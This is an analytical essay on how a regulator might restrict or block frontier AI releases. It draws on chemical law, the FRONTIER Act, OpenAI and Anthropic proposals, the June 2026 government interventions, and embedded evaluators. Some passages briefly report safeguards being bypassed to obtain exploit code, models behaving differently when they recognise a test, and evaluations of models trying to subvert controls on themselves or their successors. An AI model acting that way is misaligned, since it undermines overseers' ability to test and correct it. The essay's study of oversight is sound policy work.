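Based on these numbers, a single default for every model would probably be a mistake. For a closed model on well-guarded computers, the best default seems to be release under light conditions while the review continues. If the conditions removed 90 percent of the extra risk in the high case, they would be worth about $74 million over the month, which would justify them if they cost the developer less than a quarter of its revenue. Logging and a strict biology filter would probably cost less than that, but a limit of a few hundred customers probably wouldn't.

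For open weights, the better default is a hold with one 30-day extension, after which a named official must decide and publish the reasons. If the official doesn't decide, the hold should continue, and the developer should be able to ask a court to order a decision within days. A continued hold would be hard on a developer whose model is harmless, but it can be lifted at any time, whereas released weights can't be recalled.

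## What the regulator can do with its finding

A regulator that finishes its review can respond in many ways, from a private letter to an order that takes the model off the market. Suppose it tests the invented model from earlier sections and finds that the safeguards stop only 80 percent of attacks, when the developer had claimed 95 percent. The residual risk is then 1 in 5,000 a year, twice the limit of 1 in 10,000. These are the possible responses, from weakest to strongest:

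| Response | Example | Yearly risk from the invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Private advice | GDPR consultation | 1 in 5,000 if the developer ignores it |
| Published findings | OpenAI's proposal for CAISI | 1 in 5,000 unless publicity changes the developer's mind |
| Negotiated conditions | TSCA consent order | 1 in 20,000 if a better filter stops 95 percent |
| Limited release | First release of GPT-5.6 | 1 in 50,000 if vetting keeps out nine attackers in ten |
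| Temporary suspension | FRONTIER Act emergency order | Close to zero until the order ends |
| Refusal | TSCA prohibition | Close to zero |
| Recall | Withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 | Close to zero from then on, if nobody has copied the weights |

The last three figures cover only misuse by customers, not harm the model could do inside the company or after a theft. Advice works well when the developer didn't know about a problem, as with the filters that Anthropic's contractors bypassed. Publishing a finding can raise the risk for a while because attackers learn that the filter is weak, so a regulator should normally let the developer fix it first.

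### Conditions in chemical law

Chemical regulators mostly use the middle of this range. From the 2016 amendments to April 2025, the EPA restricted about 44 new chemicals for every one it blocked or held back. Even if every withdrawn notice was effectively a refusal, restrictions would still outnumber refusals two to one.

The EPA usually acts through a consent order, which it drafts and the company signs. For the solvent in the earlier example, an order might require masks that cut exposure tenfold, forbid the factory from discharging the solvent into rivers, and cap production until the company completes a study of lung damage. If the study goes well, the company can ask the EPA to relax the order.

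A consent order binds only the company that signs it. Once that company starts production, the chemical goes on the inventory, and a competitor could make it without filing a premanufacture notice or meeting the order's conditions, such as supplying masks. The EPA closes this gap with a significant new use rule. The rule treats any use outside the order's conditions as new, so every other maker must either keep to those conditions or notify the EPA at least 90 days before departing from them. Since 2016, the EPA has been required, within 90 days of issuing an order, to start work on such a rule or publish its reasons for not doing so.

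An AI regulator would need a similar rule. Otherwise, a developer that consults and accepts a strict biology filter could lose customers to a rival that never consulted. The rule would be harder to write than a chemical one, because a solvent has a fixed identity and no two models are the same. It would have to cover any model that shows a certain ability in tests, and the regulator would have to update those tests often.

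REACH also puts a time limit on permission. When the European Commission authorises a substance of very high concern, it normally attaches conditions, such as monitoring workers' exposure, and sets a review date. The European Chemicals Agency's committees usually recommend a review period of 4, 7 or 12 years. To keep its permission, the company must file a new report at least 18 months before that period ends. The Commission can review an authorisation earlier if circumstances change. It rarely refuses an application outright.

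Seven years is far too long for a frontier model, but an expiry date is a useful idea. If permission lasted six months, the developer would have to show twice a year that its safeguards still worked against the latest methods of attack. With 30 models on the market, the regulator would have to review 60 renewals a year. If each took a team one week, a single team could not finish them all in a year, so a regulator should probably set expiry dates only for the riskiest models.

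### What OpenAI and Anthropic would allow

Under OpenAI's June blueprint, CAISI, as the regulator, could recommend changes after evaluating a model, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to deploy, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them.

Publicity does put some pressure on developers. A bank might avoid a model that CAISI had criticised, and after an accident a court might treat an ignored warning as evidence of negligence. The blueprint also includes an indirect sanction, since it would ban federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. But this would only punish developers for skipping the evaluation, so a company that did badly in it and ignored every recommendation could apparently keep its government customers. OpenAI also writes that no single lab should decide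 the pace of AI innovation, which fits poorly with letting each lab decide on its own releases.

In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) argues that there should ultimately be a way to block or deter the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. It gives legislators several options and suggests they could start with a lighter version. Developers above the proposal's thresholds for computing power and money would report at least every six months on the risk that remains after safeguards in four areas: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. An independent evaluator would then publish a review of the report.

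A government agency could step in if it found one of four violations:

- The company has not completed or published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The company's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, "even taking active safeguards into account".

The last of these is a residual risk test, and it is the closest the AI proposals come to a blocking power based on such risk. The agency could seek a fine, a ban on releasing further covered models until the company corrects the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic gives no amounts, but penalties for missing reports and evaluations would rise with repeated violations and the company's global revenue.

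The plan has a timing problem. The company would publish much of this evidence when it releases a model, or months later, so the agency would often act only after the release. The ban would then apply to the company's next model, and the risky one would stay on sale unless the case was extreme.

Anthropic also lists ways to limit the agency. The agency might have to ask a court for each remedy, with temporary measures available if a catastrophe is imminent. It might also be barred from acting on its own assessment of the risk. This second limit would stop it from acting on classified knowledge, which is one of the main things a government can add to a review. For example, if the developer and its evaluator both believe that the safeguards stop 95 percent of attacks, but CAISI's classified tests show 80 percent, the agency could not act on the lower figure.

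### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would create a stronger power, but only for emergencies. The Secretary of Commerce could stop a company from developing, releasing or internally using a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could also cover only certain customers or apply only until a particular safeguard is in place, which would let the Secretary impose conditions.

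The Secretary can first issue a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this if the danger is too imminent. A developer that receives an order on 1 March can request a hearing until 11 March. If it does so on the last day, the Secretary must decide by 10 April. The Secretary must share the evidence behind the order and carries the burden of proof.

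The provisional order lapses after 45 days, on 15 April, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, until 14 July if the Secretary signs it on the last possible day. The Secretary can renew it repeatedly, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. A company that violates an order could pay up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison.

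These deadlines are much tighter than TSCA's, but the developer would wait a long time for an independent judge. The Secretary can choose the hearing officer, and no court could review a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until there was a final one. A developer whose model earns $3 billion a year would lose about $370 million in revenue in 45 days. After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington. The court must set a schedule within 10 days, but it can overturn the order only if the order is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

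"Imminent" is a higher bar than "still high after safeguards" because the danger must also be close in time. In the canoe example, a trip without a rescue boat carries a high residual risk on any day, but the danger is imminent only when a storm is crossing the lake. A regulator could reasonably find a risk of 1 in 5,000 a year unacceptable, but that is about 1 in 1.8 million on any given day, so the regulator could still struggle to convince a court that a catastrophe was close.

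The bill does not clearly separate imminent catastrophic risks from other catastrophic risks. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of mass harm. Under a literal reading, any model that poses a material risk of mass harm today would meet both standards, leaving almost no difference between them. A court would probably require more than that, since the bill calls these orders emergency orders. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary would lift an order once "the risk has passed", which also suggests a temporary danger. If a model's risk is high but not imminent, the bill relies mainly on assessors' recommendations and the developer's reports on how it will follow them.

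### The interventions of June 2026

The US government has already restricted two companies' models without a law written for the purpose. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had the company's strongest safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. News Times (2026), reprinting a Bloomberg story, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required a licence for such access and threatened civil and criminal penalties, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so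 it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said every model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It argued that no developer can prevent every such bypass, and that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government published no contrary evidence when it issued the order.

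The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is a set of export regulations that let the department tell a company it needs a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China.

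Using this kind of directive to control access to an AI model was new. Mayer Brown points out that under three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, remote access to software was not an export. Congress was also still considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department lacked the power to control it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, partly on that ground.

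The restrictions ended in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick let a list of partners use Mythos 5 after concluding that appropriate safeguards were in place. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, although it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Cybersecurity News (2026) reported that Anthropic had also agreed to report security risks and to work with the government on how it releases future models. The department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

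OpenAI's case looked more voluntary. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request and objected to making this "the long-term default". It also reported that the model had not reached the company's own Critical threshold for hacking. CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions.

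| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions began | 12 June, three days after release | 26 June, at release |
| Form | Order requiring an export licence | Request from the government |
| Legal basis | Export control law | None cited; OpenAI agreed |
| Access | Nobody at first; listed partners could use Mythos 5 from 26 June | About 20 approved companies at first |
| Restrictions ended | 30 June, after 18 days | 9 July, after 13 days |

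*OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) calls GPT-5.6 the first American frontier model that the government cleared through an access process. The White House rejects that description. An official told Axios, "No such permission is required or granted," and pointed to Executive Order 14409.

Trump had signed that order only ten days before the letter to Anthropic. Under its disclaimer, which the law firm Ropes & Gray quotes, nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The disclaimer prevents officials from using that section to justify licensing, but it doesn't stop the Commerce Department from requiring a licence under another law, as the department did with Anthropic. The official was right that no rule required OpenAI to get permission. But OpenAI agreed to the request two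 weeks after its competitor Anthropic had lost its best models because of the letter, and refusing would have been hard.

### Whether the regulator should be able to refuse

The chemical figures are a good argument for giving the regulator the power to block a deployment, even if it hardly ever uses it. Companies sign the EPA's orders because they can't sell their chemicals otherwise. If CAISI could only make recommendations, a developer with $3 billion a year at stake could accept the cheap ones and ignore the rest.

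The events of June add another argument, since the government will probably intervene anyway if a model alarms officials. Anthropic had just lost two models when it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The FRONTIER Act would go some way towards this by requiring an emergency order to give a reason, describe any fix for the problem and state what would end the restriction. Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were needed, and the public could read it only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog.

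The bill would have helped less with speed. Anthropic's models were under export controls for 18 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, those 18 days could have passed before the Secretary had to decide on a hearing, and well before a court could review the order. A right to go to court within about a week would be better protection, even if the judge could consider only whether the Secretary had plausible evidence.

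The bill would also make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This rule is meant to prevent improvised orders, but it applies only when the official gives that risk as the reason. The June letter was about technology reaching foreign intelligence services, and a future Secretary could give the same reason to avoid the bill's hearings and deadlines. Congress could fix this by extending the rule to any order that restricts a model mainly because of what it can do.

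Political misuse is probably the most serious objection to a blocking power. An administration could delay a launch to punish a company for public criticism or to help a competitor, and even the threat of a delay might be enough to pressure a company. The FRONTIER Act would leave the decision to one political appointee, who must consult the department's AI security official but can overrule that official. The June directive had few checks either. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). A House letter of 18 June had asked whether the department followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

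Anthropic's proposal offers a partial remedy by requiring the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standard. A company could then challenge an order by showing that the agency had left a similar model alone. In June the government forced one company to withdraw its models and asked another to limit a release. There may have been good reasons for the difference, such as the Amazon report, but outsiders could not check them.

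A blocking power could also entrench the largest companies. OpenAI could afford to keep experts in Washington, and Anthropic promised the government dedicated staff and computing power. A start-up with one product might not survive a 45-day suspension that would do little harm to a large company. Exempting small companies, as Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds do, would protect them, but some may have dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has no such exemption. The regulator might do better to pay for its own tests of small developers' models and decide their cases first.

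Blocking a model is also less useful if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. If that is right, the recall took a tool away from defenders and denied attackers very little. Although marginal risk is a poor test of who must consult, it is a better test of what to forbid, because by then the regulator has the evidence to compare the models itself.

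The case for letting a regulator refuse a release is strongest for open-weight models. A regulator can suspend a closed model when an attack begins, but it must act on an open-weight model before release, when no attack is under way. The FRONTIER Act's bar is therefore hardest to meet where a block would do the most good. For open releases, the law should let the regulator refuse when the residual risk exceeds the limit, whether or not the danger is imminent. The regulator should first have to show that no condition, such as removing dangerous biology knowledge from the model before release, would bring the risk below the limit.

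## Who should judge the remaining risk

Before a regulator can refuse a release, somebody has to estimate the remaining risk, and somebody has to decide whether society should accept it. The estimate is a technical matter. If the developer of the invented model claims that its safeguards stop 95 percent of attacks and the regulator's testers find 80 percent, more testing can show which figure is closer to the truth. Testing cannot determine whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year is tolerable, because that is a political judgment. In the canoe example, an instructor can estimate the chance that a child drowns, but the parents and the school board should decide whether a day on the lake is worth that risk.

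Estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it are not completely separate jobs. An assessor who reports the pessimistic end of a range has already made a small decision about how careful society should be. Giving the two jobs to different people still helps, because an official who does both and wants a model released can lower the estimate instead of publicly defending the decision to accept the risk.

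### How the chemical laws divide the work

REACH divides the work of judging risk more clearly than the American AI proposals do. When a company asks to keep using a substance of very high concern, ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment examines the danger and whether the company's protective measures work. Its Committee for Socio-Economic Analysis examines the benefits and the alternatives. EU member states nominate the members of both committees, and ECHA's management board appoints them. The committees only advise the European Commission, which grants or refuses permission after member states vote on its draft decision.

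This makes it obvious when the EU is accepting a risk. In the 2014 case described earlier, the socio-economic committee's opinion made authorisation possible even though the applicants had not satisfied the risk committee. If a committee's members can't agree, ECHA publishes the minority's position and reasons along with the majority's.

The process is slow, but the experts aren't the main cause. For chromium trioxide, the committees gave their opinions 16 months after the application, and the Commission took another 51 months to decide.

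Under TSCA, EPA scientists estimate a chemical's risk, and EPA managers decide whether the risk is unreasonable and what restrictions to impose. Keeping both jobs in one agency saves a step, but the managers who hear companies' complaints about delay also write the scientists' performance reviews.

In 2021, four scientists who assessed new chemicals at the EPA complained that managers had pressed them to play down hazards and had changed or deleted their findings. A fifth scientist later joined them. In September 2024, the agency's inspector general concluded that managers had retaliated against three of the scientists through poor performance ratings, a reassignment and the denial of an award. The inspector general did not find that all of the treatment the scientists complained about was retaliation, and did not determine in these reports whether their assessments of the chemicals were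 right. In 2023, the inspector general had separately found that the new chemicals program lacked complete guidance for its reviews, which makes it harder to tell an improper change from an ordinary correction.

A manager must be able to overrule a scientist, who may be wrong, but the original estimate should stay in the file. If a tester at CAISI puts a model's risk at 1 in 5,000 and the director changes it to 1 in 20,000, the record should include both figures and the director's signed reasons. Developers' lawyers would use such records to challenge decisions, but keeping them still seems worthwhile.

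### Six possible judges

| Judge | Knowledge | Independence | Access | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Best on its own model | Very low | Complete | Fastest | To its owners, and to courts after an accident |
| Paid outside verifier | Good, but few exist | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Whatever the contract or law provides | Fast | Can lose clients or a licence |
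| Government testing body | Good if it can hire | High from companies, lower from politicians | Needs a legal right to it | Depends on staff numbers | To ministers and legislators |
| Security agency | Best on attackers | High from companies, but has its own uses for the models | Unique access to secret intelligence | Fast | Mostly hidden from the public |
| Expert panel | Broad | Good if members disclose their interests | Relies on files from others | Slow, since members have other jobs | Weak, though it can publish its reasons |
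| Elected official | Little | Exposed to lobbying | Relies on briefings | Fast once briefed | To voters |

The six are suited to different parts of the decision, and none is suited to all of it. A testing body could estimate the risk, using a security agency's figures on attackers and a verifier's knowledge of the company. Elected officials could set the limit on acceptable risk in advance, with advice from a panel. A security agency seems a poor choice for the whole job, because it may want a model with strong hacking abilities for itself and can't explain its reasoning in public.

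### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would give much of the judgment to private "independent verification organizations". Under the bill's July text, each one needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security. It must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it will check that developers fix problems. The Under Secretary would write the detailed conflict-of-interest rules, which must require verifiers to report their funding sources and audit their own personnel and leadership.

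The developer would still hire its own verifier. The bill sets stricter rules for a separate annual audit of whether large developers follow their own frameworks. It bans financial interests between the auditor and the company, as well as payments that depend on the audit's results. The bill leaves such details for verifiers to the Under Secretary, but Congress could apply the same bans to them.

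A verifier would have a right of access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't press for softer wording after seeing the final version. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier another seven to judge whether that response is adequate. If new evidence undermined an earlier favourable report, the verifier would have seven days to file a correction.

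The emergency procedure is faster. If a verifier determines that a model's precautions are inadequate in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order. But the 72 hours start only when the verifier reaches that conclusion, so a hesitant verifier could spend weeks deciding after the first alarming test result.

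A verifier would lose its licence if its plan was misleading, its independence was compromised or its methods became obsolete. It would also lose it if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate precautions, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a strong reason to be strict, and perhaps to pad their reports with recommendations. But the bill also weakens their incentive to be careful by protecting them from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence, so a merely careless verifier would not have to pay damages.

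The bill's main flaw here is that the verifier must also answer the political question. Under the bill, precautions are acceptable if a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a private organisation would have to weigh future medical discoveries against a chance of mass death. Skill at testing models doesn't qualify it to make that judgment. With a fixed risk limit for all models, it wouldn't have to.

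It could also easily be late 2028 before verifiers started work. If Congress passed an identical bill on 1 March 2027, the department would have until late August to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have a year after the first suitable licence to hire a verifier.

### Government assessors or private ones

In her markup for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan doubts that the private auditing system proposed in OpenAI's blueprint is needed. She compares it with FedRAMP, a federal program that uses private assessors to check cloud computing services because there are too many for the government to handle. There are only about five frontier developers, so government employees could assess them directly. She thinks this could be faster to set up, because hardly any qualified private auditors exist yet. It would also keep the work close to classified information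 and avoid the conflict of interest of a company paying its own auditor.

The small size of the market supports Khan's argument. With five developers, the FRONTIER Act would require as few as ten regular reports a year. If three verifiers shared those five clients, most would have no more than two each, and a verifier that lost one of its two clients would lose half its income. Khan mentions rotation and independent selection as standard remedies. A regulator could go further by assigning verifiers to developers and paying the verifiers from a common fund.

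Five developers can still create a lot of work for assessors, since each releases several models a year and uses others internally. Khan accepts that a mix of government and private assessors would be reasonable as that work grows.

The best argument for private assessors is that they can find money and staff quickly. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, about seven times the maximum Congress allotted to CAISI's predecessor in 2024. Private assessors also offer a second opinion, and no president can order them to change an estimate. The EPA scientists' experience suggests that this protection has some value.

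OpenAI supports both federal testing and independent audits in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). Its head of global affairs argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems, because states lack the necessary expertise and access to classified systems.

A government body could also become too close to the industry, because it would need to hire people from the companies it tests. Khan recommends recusal rules and cooling-off periods for these hires. She also warns that whoever writes the tests decides in practice what counts as dangerous, so the public body should have the final say over methods even if companies help to develop them. People move easily between companies and government. Of the 18 writers and advisers on *Trust but Verify*, one now works at Anthropic, one at OpenAI and one at the California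 emergency office that receives incident reports under SB 53. These moves don't suggest misconduct, and a regulator that excluded everyone with such connections would struggle to find staff.

A mix of private and government evaluation seems sensible even now. Private evaluators could work inside each company all year, while a small government team tests the riskiest models and has a right to see the private evaluators' evidence.

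### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The first part of that arrangement already exists in voluntary form. Its supporters argue that evaluators who see only a finished model miss too much. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons: some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that testing the final version could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face.

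Developers used to have more control over what evaluators published. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's (2026) post on its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had a similar veto over the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues.

Both companies have since offered better terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members also received company equipment and workspace. Their access is close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company.

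| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | On site, within an agreed scope |
| Duration | Meant to be ongoing | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
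| Publication | METR publishes its results; Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently; OpenAI can request a delay |

OpenAI's pilots vary in scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will check whether models try to subvert the controls on them or their successors, from training through to internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower review of how well the company's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. Evaluators with such limited assignments would probably not notice a filter switched off elsewhere in the company.

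On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge, but praises the choice of partners and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do anything.

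Redactions do less damage if readers know about them. Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. In its November review of the August risk report's section on automated research, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether the findings depended much on the missing material. Readers then know how far to trust the conclusion but still can't check it, so a regulator should receive the full version.

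Delays also have a legitimate purpose, since they give developers time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include this time (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). But the delay needs a fixed maximum, perhaps 30 days, and the evaluator should be free to tell the regulator immediately.

Gyges (2026) makes the harshest criticism of these arrangements in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and too many personal ties to the company, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties that close would probably have to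 step aside. Friendships are harder to regulate than owning part of the company or depending on it financially, both of which Anthropic's criteria rule out for evaluators.

METR's record so far counts against the strongest version of this criticism. It publicly disagreed with Anthropic over whether the company's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, which a captured evaluator would have had good reason to avoid. The objection that evaluators lack authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but an AI company can end its evaluators' access, while a bank can't remove its supervisors. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. A law could fix this by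 making access a condition of releasing the riskiest models.

### Who should set the limit

The experts in the Oxford survey did not want companies or governments to set thresholds alone. Schuett and colleagues asked them to rate five options on the scale from −2 to 2:

| Who should set thresholds | Average score |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
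| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

"Companies alone" had the lowest score of all 98 statements in the survey. Participants strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set (1.54), which is likely one reason for the low score. The EU Code of Practice is close to "companies alone" because it lets each developer write its own criteria, although the AI Office can challenge the result.

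Participants preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to state actors (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79) for checking whether a model exceeds a threshold. This gives some support to the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers over the government assessors Khan prefers. But the gap is modest, and participants weren't asked who should choose or pay the third parties.

Participants from companies were less supportive of oversight. When asked whether a developer should notify an independent public body if a model exceeds a capability threshold, they averaged 0.50, compared with 1.33 for everyone else.

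A panel of this kind can advise well on a limit, but it is poorly suited to making the final decision because the public doesn't elect its members and can't remove them if the limit turns out badly. It would be better for the panel to publish a recommended limit and for the legislature, or a minister who answers to it, to adopt or change that limit and explain why. They could revisit it every year or two, but not while a model is under review, when its developer would be lobbying for a higher limit.

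### Settling a disagreement

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical model still insists that it blocks 95 percent of attacks, and the regulator's testers still insist on 80 percent. Both sides could agree on what counts as a successful attack, and a third team could then run 200 new ones. About 10 would succeed if the developer is right and about 40 if the testers are, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The test might take a week or two.

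No experiment can show how many groups would try to misuse the model. The law should use the intelligence agencies' estimate of that number by default, as long as the developer gets a summary of the reasons for it and can respond.

Any remaining dispute could go to a small standing panel of experts. Each side would submit its estimate in writing, and the panel would give its own within ten days. The losing estimate would stay on the record, as minority positions do in ECHA's committees. The panel would decide only how large the risk is, and an official would then apply the limit. The higher estimate should count until the panel finishes, so that a developer can't gain by dragging out the argument. The drawback is that a mistaken reviewer could hold up a safe model for a few weeks.

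The FRONTIER Act has a procedure like this only for redactions. If federal officials or a participating state attorney general think a developer has removed too much from a public report, the Under Secretary has 30 days to review the redaction. If the disagreement is about the risk itself, the verifier can call the developer's response inadequate, and the Under Secretary can order another assessment. But the bill assigns nobody to settle the disagreement except in an emergency. A developer that promised only minor changes would apparently comply, unless the department's rules made the verifier's recommendations binding.

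### People outside the country

A US regulator answers to American voters, but people all over the world use American models, and an engineered virus could spread worldwide. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's population, so if a pandemic killed 10 million people evenly across the world, about 400,000 of them would be American. A regulator that counted only American deaths would ignore the other 96 percent. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't limit the victims to Americans, but the bill doesn't require verifiers to give foreign deaths equal weight.

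The EU can protect its own residents to some extent, because developers want to sell there and must follow its rules. Kenya has much less leverage. Altman has proposed an international forum led by the United States. Lehane quotes him as saying it would make the technology available to countries that "participate and follow the rules". Members might gain some influence over the standards, but people in countries that stayed out would face the same pandemic without any say in those standards.

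The survey's participants supported input from intergovernmental organisations (1.19) and from the people most affected by the risks (1.04). But the participants were not very representative of the people most affected, since two-thirds of those who gave a location lived in the United States, Britain, France or Canada.

The American regulator could be required to count all deaths equally, wherever they occur, and to accept evidence from foreign testing bodies during a review. If the UK AI Security Institute found a way past a model's biology filter, for example, the regulator would have to reply in writing before the model's release. Countries without a testing body could send their concerns through a foreign one that has the staff to investigate them. These requirements are more realistic than giving every country a veto, which would block almost every release and which no American government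 would accept.
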